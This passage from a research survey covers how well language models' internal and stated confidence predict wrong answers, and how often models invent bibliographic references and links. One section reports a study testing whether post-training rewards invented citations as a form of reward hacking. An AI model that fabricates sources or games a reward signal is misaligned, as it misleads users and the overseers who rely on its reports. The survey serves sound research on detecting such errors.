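Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little written about them online, turned 150 claims from the biographies into questions, and asked GPT-4 for fresh answers. Semantic entropy again detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

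The main limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that semantic entropy is zero when a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Grouping can also go wrong, as in one of their examples, where the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date. Questions with several right answers cause false alarms too, as they do for simple agreement. Consistency checks on references use the same idea and share these limits.

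### When a model's check of its own answer helps

Checking an answer with P(True) takes one extra question rather than nine extra samples. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) examined whether that extra question is worth asking, using five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model picked the multiple-choice option with the highest average log-probability per token and then judged whether its choice was correct.

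The results varied by question set. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's self-check had an AUROC of 0.886, while its average log-probability scored 0.555. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the self-check scored only 0.667, against 0.593 for the average log-probability. TinyLlama's self-check scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong choices than in its right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may recognise weak reasoning but miss a fluently worded falsehood. A model that has learned a popular myth would tend to give it as the answer and then approve it. But the two question sets differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish this explanation.

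The self-check's gain on ARC-Challenge is partly due to a weak alternative, because the average log-probability was close to chance for every model. Summing the log-probabilities without dividing by length gave Qwen2.5 7B an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, where it beat the self-check without extra computation. Size alone didn't make a model good at checking itself, since a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance on either set.

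### From the internal signal to the stated number

If these signals carry useful information, a model's stated confidence could in principle carry it too. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with token probability in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave 2,522 American medical licensing questions to nine models from 2024 or earlier, three from OpenAI and six open ones. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave that letter.

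| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability was better than stated confidence at identifying wrong answers in all nine models. GPT-4o, for example, got 89% of the questions right. If a doctor checked only the answers that fell below the best cut-off for token probability, they would check about 28% of its answers and find 87% of the errors. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, they would check about 38% and find 74%. The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same questions they tested them on, so the results would probably be slightly worse on new questions.

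The token probabilities were still too high. GPT-4's median was 100% after rounding, so the useful differences were fractions of a percentage point. The probabilities ranked answers well but needed rescaling before anyone could read them as chances of being right. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because they did not provide token probabilities at the time.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for where the information is lost inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers looked for a direction in that space along which the point's position predicts how often the model answers a question correctly, which they measured by sampling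 50 answers. In the Qwen base model, position along one such direction had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

They then looked for the direction that predicts the confidence the model states. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Randomly chosen directions in so large a space are also nearly at right angles, so these two are about as unrelated as chance would make them. The two signals could still be correlated, because activations vary more along some directions than others.

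The steering test provides evidence that a model's activations affect the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar used 11 prompts to make a model state high or low confidence about the same question, and averaged the differences between the resulting activations to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations, or subtracting it, changed the number the model wrote. On trivia questions, Mistral's average stated confidence was 56.2% without steering, 34.5% when steered strongly down and 94.5% when steered strongly up. Qwen's average ranged only from 45.5% to 67.8%. Directions taken from base models also changed stated confidence in their post-trained versions.

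The researchers used this to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they estimated the chance of success from the activations and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen. The method averages 50 confidence statements per question and requires access to the activations, so a user of a commercial chatbot couldn't apply it.

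Token probability was the worst signal in this experiment, with an ECE of at least 68% in every model, although it had been the better signal in the medical study. The medical models chose a letter immediately, while these models first worked through a mathematics problem, and a written solution makes its conclusion look likely. Token probability is therefore a better guide to the accuracy of a short, direct answer than to that of an answer reached through long reasoning.

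Gemma 3 4B, a still smaller model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57.2% right (Cacioli, 2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*). Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. The spread of probability over the first token reached 0.701, and classifiers applied to its activations reached up to 0.837. (Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten sampled answers, but that score is based on how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key.) Cash and colleagues suggested that models may lack a feeling of struggling to remember, but at least this network contained a sign of difficulty that its stated confidence mostly failed to reflect.

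### Training a model to state what it computes

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma to state this information, following a preregistered plan. Each training example paired an answer with a confidence level based on how many of ten attempts were right. The plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly every example showed high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. Cacioli then made a second attempt, which was not in the plan, and included the questions the model got wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model then almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

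Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The researchers then rewarded calibration directly by training Qwen3-8B with a reward that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve.

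The explanation is that this kind of training learns only from numbers the model actually tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating confidence $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward, the push towards that number is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can state either 95% or 30%. The average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.63 for stating 95%. If the model states 30% once in a hundred times, reward training pushes it towards 30% with a strength of about 0.004. If it states 30% half the time, the push is about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. A proposed remedy is to train the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence before applying the reward. Adding this step improved both calibration and discrimination across five versions of reward training.

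### Separate signals for the parts of a reference

A reference can be right in some parts and wrong in others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters write 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory. The models were least accurate on authors. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them.

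The researchers then trained classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect errors in each field of a reference, such as the author list or title. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, which is close to chance. A signal that the author list is wrong is therefore little evidence about whether the title is wrong, and a single "90% sure" for the whole reference can't convey the confidence in each. The classifiers read each field after the model had written it, so these results don't show that the errors could be predicted beforehand.

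To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons, single units in the network, that were more active when a field was wrong. They found between 30 and 224 for each field, out of about 1.8 million. They then had the model write references with those neurons switched off or amplified:

| Field | Correct normally | That field's neurons off | Random neurons off | That field's neurons at four times normal |
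|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| Identifier (DOI) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching neurons off improved titles and authors, made little difference to identifiers, and made years and venues slightly worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is six or seven references. Amplification had a much larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct identifiers to 2.4%, so it may have disrupted the model's ability to write references in general. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison. The study provides stronger support for using internal signals to flag doubtful fields than for switching neurons off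 to repair references.

### What readers infer

Even an accurate internal signal is of little use to a reader if the model's wording doesn't reflect it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its answers and a 50% chance on the rest. Its internal confidence matches these chances, but it writes every answer in the same assured tone. A reader who gives every answer an 85% chance of being right is 15 points too confident on average, since the model's average accuracy is 70%. The model's internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.74, but the reader's confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

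In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people multiple-choice and short-answer questions with answers and explanations from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When they saw the models' default explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

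Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Chat assistants often explain their answers at length, and they can explain a wrong answer in as much detail as a right one.

The researchers also varied how much certainty the explanations expressed. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust came closer to that confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a model can convey some information about its confidence in ordinary language, without giving a percentage. The match is still approximate, because people interpret the same phrase differently. And if a model has learned a falsehood and gives it a high probability, wording that matches its confidence will make readers more likely to believe the falsehood.

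## Experiments on references written from memory

Unlike an explanation, a reference leaves a model little room to hedge. Its authors, title, journal and year look equally definite whether or not the work exists, so researchers have to look up the works to find out how often models invent references.

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics, like those American students write in their first year at university. They then searched for all 636 cited works in databases, on publishers' websites and in the journal issues. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, although they cited only 33 chapters in total.

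Walters and Wilder counted a cited work as real if they found one with nearly the same title and authors. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a metadata error, most often in the year or the volume, issue or page numbers. One of the 84 reviews included a warning that its bibliography entries did not represent actual sources.

### Twenty-six models from 2023 to 2026

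In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. None could search the web. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply the missing reference in full. A complete answer gave the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, a code that leads to the paper's record.

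A program searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found a title at least 90% similar, a person checked that it wasn't a different paper with a similar name. No language model took part in the classification, so a grading model's own mistakes could not affect the results. Each of the 24,518 responses fell into one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Share of responses |
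|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The paper exists and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The paper exists but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Invented | No index lists a matching paper | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The share of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The overall figure of 55.4% therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

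Verifiable references could contain metadata errors. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. A model could shorten the list with "et al.", but the names it gave had to match the start of the real list in order. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the others.

The models with the most verifiable references differed widely on authors:

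| Model | Verifiable | Authors right, among verifiable references | Right in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 54.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers almost as often but usually got their authors wrong. Readers who look up its references will find most of the papers and can correct the names, but they will publish many errors if they copy the references unchecked. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a similar gap in the default version of that chatbot, which may have been able to browse. The chatbot invented only 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics, but fewer than half were entirely correct.

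Claude Opus 4.8 invented references for the smallest share of requests, partly because it often declined to answer. Out of every 1,000 requests, it declined 521 and invented a reference for 102, so 21.3% of the 479 references it gave were invented. For someone who already has a reference from the model, the share of given references that are invented is what matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on that measure, since it answered nearly every request and invented 13.0% of its references.

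Whenever several sizes of a developer's models were tested, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of references that could be verified rose from 0.9% with 8 billion parameters to 12.9% with 235 billion. This fits Kalai and colleagues' proposal that networks invent references because they lack the capacity to store them all, though models of different sizes may also differ in their training.

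The passages may have been harder than usual. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was a made-up one that had appeared in print, so there may be no real paper that fits. The models hardly ever reproduced these made-up references. Instead they generated new ones, whose titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. Topaz and colleagues checked only whether each paper existed and its details were right, so a real paper on the wrong subject could still count as correct.

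### Why the same model gets different rates

In two other large comparisons, models chose which works to cite. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Among the 331,809 references the researchers could read, the invented share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The models could search online in some runs, so these rates don't reflect memory alone, although search had no consistent effect. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten mostly small or mid-sized models on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The invented share ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

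Two models appear in all three studies, with very different results:

| Share of references not confirmed | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 29% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 34% | 64% |

The rules for confirming a reference get stricter from left to right. Xu and colleagues required only a matching title, Naser also scored the authors and year, and the last column counts every response without a real paper and a working identifier, including refusals. But stricter rules can't fully explain the differences in rates, because Llama's rate was lower in Naser's study than in Xu and colleagues'.

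Accuracy also depends on the task, because a model that can choose what to cite can pick famous works, while a model filling a gap in a passage needs a particular kind of paper. Naser found that the median citation count of the real works cited ranged from about 360 to 1,130 across models, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. GPT-4o's results are consistent with this. When it wrote reviews of three psychiatric conditions for *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, the author list was wrong in 15% of its references to real works, compared with 70% in Topaz and colleagues' test. Topaz and colleagues' strict rule for author lists may account for some of that difference.

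Models also invent fewer references on well-known subjects. Naser reports that in those psychiatric reviews, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders. Xu and colleagues found average rates from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Even for DeepSeek V3.1, their best model, the rate ranged from 3% to 53% across fields.

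### How the matching rule changes the result

Naser gave each reference a score from 0 to 100, based mostly on how closely its title matched a real one, and counted any reference below 80 as invented. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduced the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's references counted as invented from 56.8% to 22.8%. Across all ten models, the share fell from 41.7% to 17.4%.

The lower cut-off seems more accurate. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them to be real. So most of the references counted as invented in Naser's headline figures are probably distorted versions of real ones. The cut-off also affects comparisons between models. The rate of invented references fell by 34 points from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini with the higher cut-off, but by only 7 with the lower one.

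In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models write 17,443 references from memory and labelled each one existing, unresolved or invented. Between 36% and 61% were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. With the standard prompt, 28% of GPT-4o's references were clearly invented and 48% were unresolved, so the true share of invented references could be anywhere from 28% to about 76%. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real. They could not settle the other 15.

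It is also unclear which prompts Naser's overall rate of invented references covers. Naser reports that models invented 74.1% of references when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for the most influential papers. The overall rate is 41.7%, which is lower than both and so can't come from these two kinds of prompt alone. The totals probably also include a third kind, described in the study's appendix, in which models picked five papers from a supplied list. Nearly all of those papers would be real, which would lower the overall rate.

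Naser does not say whether the totals include these prompts. The number of responses implies about 600 such prompts per model, enough to produce about 3,000 references. GPT-5-mini's total was 3,555, so most of its references may have come from the supplied lists, and its 11% rate may have little to do with its memory. The direction of the other result is more certain because all ten models invented more references when asked for recent work.

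### Recent dates and other demands in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues measured more directly the effect of asking for recent work. They asked four models about the same 144 claims, with and without a requirement that the references fall within a range of years, typically five years ending in 2025. The requirement cut Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references from 38.1% to 11.9% and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. Yet at most 2.7% of any model's references fell outside the range, so a check of the dates alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

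Among the references collected by Xu and colleagues, the invented share similarly rose from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers appear less often in the training text, if at all, so a recent date on a reference written from memory is a reason to check it first.

When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the share of confirmed references rose to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Perhaps only Claude Sonnet, the larger model, had memorized enough relevant references to fill the longer list.

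### Does asking for citations cause invention?

The control prompt told the ten models not to cite anything, and they gave no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser argues from this that models invent citations in response to being asked for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports a preregistered experiment on 900 questions about American case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions concern well-known works, and a third concern obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The rest can't be answered because the work they ask for does not exist. Three families of open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, answered every question at four stages of training, from the base model to the finished assistant.

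Each model saw the question alone and also with a request for at least two academic citations. This table gives the estimated share of responses containing at least one invented citation:

| | Question alone | With a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request raised the rate by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Adding three more models reduced the difference to 41.5 points. In one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 48% to 72%, as rates did in post-trained models. The other base models seldom cited anything, so the fall in their rate is not evidence of greater care. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the final post-trained version.

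A request for citations also tends to produce longer answers, which have more room for errors. A third version of the prompt therefore asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. With this version, 45% of the post-trained models' responses contained invented citations, still 28 percentage points below the rate when the prompt asked for citations.

Part of the effect comes from the number of citations, since a response with more citations has more chances to contain an invented one. Controlling for the number of citations made the effect much smaller but did not remove it.

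The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search judged most of the citations. In a hand check of 150 citations, about a fifth of those the model had labeled invented were real. The original scoring plan also accepted some false matches from the databases. The figures above are corrected for these false matches. Without the correction, the gap between base and post-trained models is 33.5 points, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for a long answer is 13 points.

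### Reward hacking or following instructions

The study's main question was why post-training has this effect. One possible explanation is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training but does worse at what the measure is supposed to represent. If people prefer answers with sources but rarely check the sources, training on their preferences will reward invented sources as much as real ones.

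The study predicted that post-training would then increase invented citations most on questions about obscure works, where a model probably can't recall the real one and so may invent one. The rate on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished assistants, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of an invented citation by about 2.4 for well-known works. The multiplier was 1.09 times as large for obscure works, a difference small enough to be chance. With the three extra models, the multiplier was slightly larger for well-known works, but the difference was again not significant.

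This null result doesn't rule out reward hacking, since a reward for citing could lead models to invent more references on every kind of question. A simple program that scored only surface features of citations gave the finished assistant's response a higher score than the base model's in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because the assistant's response contained more citations. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that invent more. The study doesn't show that the models' developers used such a reward.

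A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model asked for two citations may supply two even if it can recall none. The timing of the increase fits this explanation better, because most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, when the models learned to imitate example dialogues, before training on people's preferences began. The first stage has no reward for pleasing a reader, although its examples may have favoured answers with citations. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards.

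### A signal inside the model

The study also tested whether invented citations could be detected from the activations of Tülu 3 8B, one of the finished assistants. A classifier trained to separate true from false general statements had an AUROC of 0.947 on those statements but 0.434 on citations, no better than chance. A classifier trained on citations had an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from new questions.

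The model therefore contains information about which of its citations are invented, but a general test for truth doesn't detect that information. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' classifiers for one field of a reference missed errors in the other fields. For users, it matters whether the model's answers also reveal which citations are invented.

### Asking the model about its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the references a model had invented by asking it further questions. They had six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, each list 1,000 titles of computer science works, then searched the web for each exact title. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles, and the other models between 60% and 77%.

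The researchers then compared two kinds of question. The direct question was whether the work exists. They asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. The indirect question was who wrote the work. They asked it three times in separate conversations and had the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. They took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately to see whether their accounts agree. A model that has learned about a real work should name the same authors each time, while the names it gives for an invented work are likely to change.

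For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.878, and the best wording of the direct question had 0.887. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, but none of the methods worked well on the smaller Llama models.

The indirect method fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject real works whose authors the model doesn't know. This could be common in biomedicine, where Topaz and colleagues found the author list wrong in almost half of the references to verifiable papers. Comparing only the first author might work better there, since models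 usually got that name right.

Xu and colleagues had much worse results when they asked models directly whether references were valid. They gave each of their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the models could search online. On average, they accepted 54% of the invalid references and only 30% of the valid ones.

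Agrawal and colleagues asked models about titles the models had generated themselves and combined ten answers, while Xu and colleagues asked once about references written by others. The invalid references in Xu and colleagues' experiment had already got past reviewers, and the valid ones may have been unusually hard to find if they came from the set the researchers had to check by hand. This could help explain why the experiment's result was below chance. A single "yes, this is real" from a model is therefore weak evidence that a reference exists, especially if the reference already looks plausible.

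### Agreement between models and across repeats

Agreement on the reference itself is another signal. Naser compared how often titles turned out to be real, depending on how many models had cited them or how many times the same model had repeated them:

| How often the title appeared | Share confirmed as real |
|---|---|
| Cited by one model | 16.5% |
| Cited by two models | 87.4% |
| Cited by three or more models | 95.6% |
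| Given by a model in one of three attempts | 28.6% |
| Given by a model in at least two of three attempts | 88.9% |

Xu and colleagues also found that real references recurred more often than invented ones across repeated runs. This makes sense because there are so many plausible titles that two invented ones will rarely match. Wrong answers are more likely to match when a question has few plausible answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement was a poor substitute for stated confidence because repeated answers often contained the same error. Agreement on a reference's title should be better evidence than agreement on its year, since there are fewer plausible years.

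Naser's percentages may be too high. If they include the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, different models would have agreed on many titles because they picked from the same list. Models from one developer also tend to cite the same works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15 to 25% for most pairs.

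The filter also discards real works that only one model produces, and these are likely to be obscure. Keeping only the references that several models produce therefore gives a more reliable list, but one made up largely of famous works that a catalogue search would also have found easily.

Naser also trained a classifier to recognise invented references from their text alone. Its AUROC averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training data. Invented references named fewer authors than real ones, and 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. But the labels came from the same matching score, which gives points for the right authors and year. Real references with incomplete author lists were therefore more likely to be labelled "invented", and the classifier may partly have learned the scoring rule.

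### Whether declining separates real from invented

Declining to give a reference would be the most convenient signal for a user, because it takes no extra questions. It is informative only if the model declines mainly when it would otherwise have invented a reference. In Topaz and colleagues' test, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often enough to examine, in 52.1% and 14.9% of responses respectively, while every other model declined in less than 3%.

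Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly every request, and between 13% and 22% of its references were invented, according to published figures. Opus 4.8 declined half the requests, but 21.3% of the references it gave were still invented, so they were at best about one point more reliable than its predecessor's. Opus 4.8 may have declined almost at random, or it may recall fewer papers than Opus 4.6 and have declined mostly when it would have invented a reference. To find out which, researchers would have to make it answer the requests it declined and check the results.

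The prompt also affects how often models decline to give a citation. In the preregistered experiment, adding to the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation reduced the share of responses containing any citation from 68% to 32%. Users can easily add such an instruction, but it may also make a model withhold real references.

### Stated confidence in references

The researchers in these experiments never asked a model how sure it was of a bibliographic reference, so the results can't show how well calibrated a model's stated confidence in references is. Researchers could easily measure this by repeating Topaz and colleagues' test and asking the model for separate probabilities that the paper exists and that each field is correct.

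The closest evidence concerns references to laws. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Super which article of a data protection law covers a given matter, and how confident they were in their answer. Some questions had no correct article, and the models could always reply that there was none or that they were unsure. When a correct article existed, the models named it 94 to 100% of the time for the European Union's GDPR, but only 7 to 40% of the time for the equivalent Saudi law, whether the question was in English or Arabic.

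The models' average stated confidence was 0.95 for correct responses and 0.91 for wrong article numbers. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would still have accepted 91% of the wrong citations. The study is small, with 372 responses, only 55 of them from Gemini because of rate limits. It is also easier to give a plausible wrong article number than a plausible wrong title. The Saudi law has only 43 articles, so a wrong number usually matches a real article on another subject.

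Research on ordinary facts can't substitute for experiments on references written from memory, because its results conflict. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that stated confidence was informative in both models it tested.

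## Tests of models that can search

A model that can search can copy a reference's details from a page instead of recalling them. But searching takes several steps, and each can introduce an error.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing a query | The model doesn't search at all, or searches for the wrong thing |
| Choosing results | The system picks a page that is irrelevant or out of date |
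| Reading | The model miscopies a detail or misstates what the page claims |
| Attaching links | The model gives an address that never existed, or puts a real link beside a claim the page doesn't support |

One answer can go wrong at several of these steps. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool that searches a case database, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool retrieved a real case, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther, and presented it as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions. Another judge wrote the opinion, and hardly any later case cited it. Checking that the case exists would not have revealed these errors.

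### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight were chat models with search. The other two were deep research agents, which search and read in many rounds before writing a long report. Their answers to 100 research questions contained about 23,000 links.

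The researchers requested each page. If a link failed, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if they found a copy, because the page had once existed, and as invented if they didn't. They did not count links that returned the error code sites usually send when they block automated visitors.

Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed, and 3% to 13% were invented. This table shows five of the ten systems:

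| System | Links | Failed | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as invented may have led to real pages that went offline before anyone archived them. This error makes the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds.

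None of the failed links from four OpenAI chat models, including GPT-4o, had an archived copy. A search index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a model that copies links from search results should sometimes link to one of these. The four models may therefore have made up some of the addresses, though each gave only 300 to 400 links.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the chat models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chat models, so long research does not necessarily produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's software may allow links only to pages the agent has opened.

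On questions from experts in 32 fields, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links failed, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's failure rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

Checking links afterwards removed most of the failures. The researchers gave these three models urlhealth, a small program that tests a link and searches the archive, and let them replace links that failed. On 435 questions, the failure rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

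The final rates are probably somewhat too low. The program could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. Their breakdown of GPT-5.1's links also lists 1.8% as probably invented, which doesn't fit a failure rate of 0.6%.

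A model also has to act on the program's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed.

### Copying the details of a paper

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how accurately models report the details of a paper they can look up. BibTeX is a file format that stores each part of a reference in its own field. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash access to search and asked each model for BibTeX entries for 931 papers, providing each paper's title and first author.

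The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but they got every field right in only 50.9% of the entries. Accuracy also depended heavily on the paper. The well-known papers were the most cited from 2010 to 2022, and the recent ones were from 2025 and 2026.

| Field | All papers | Well-known | Little-cited | Recent |
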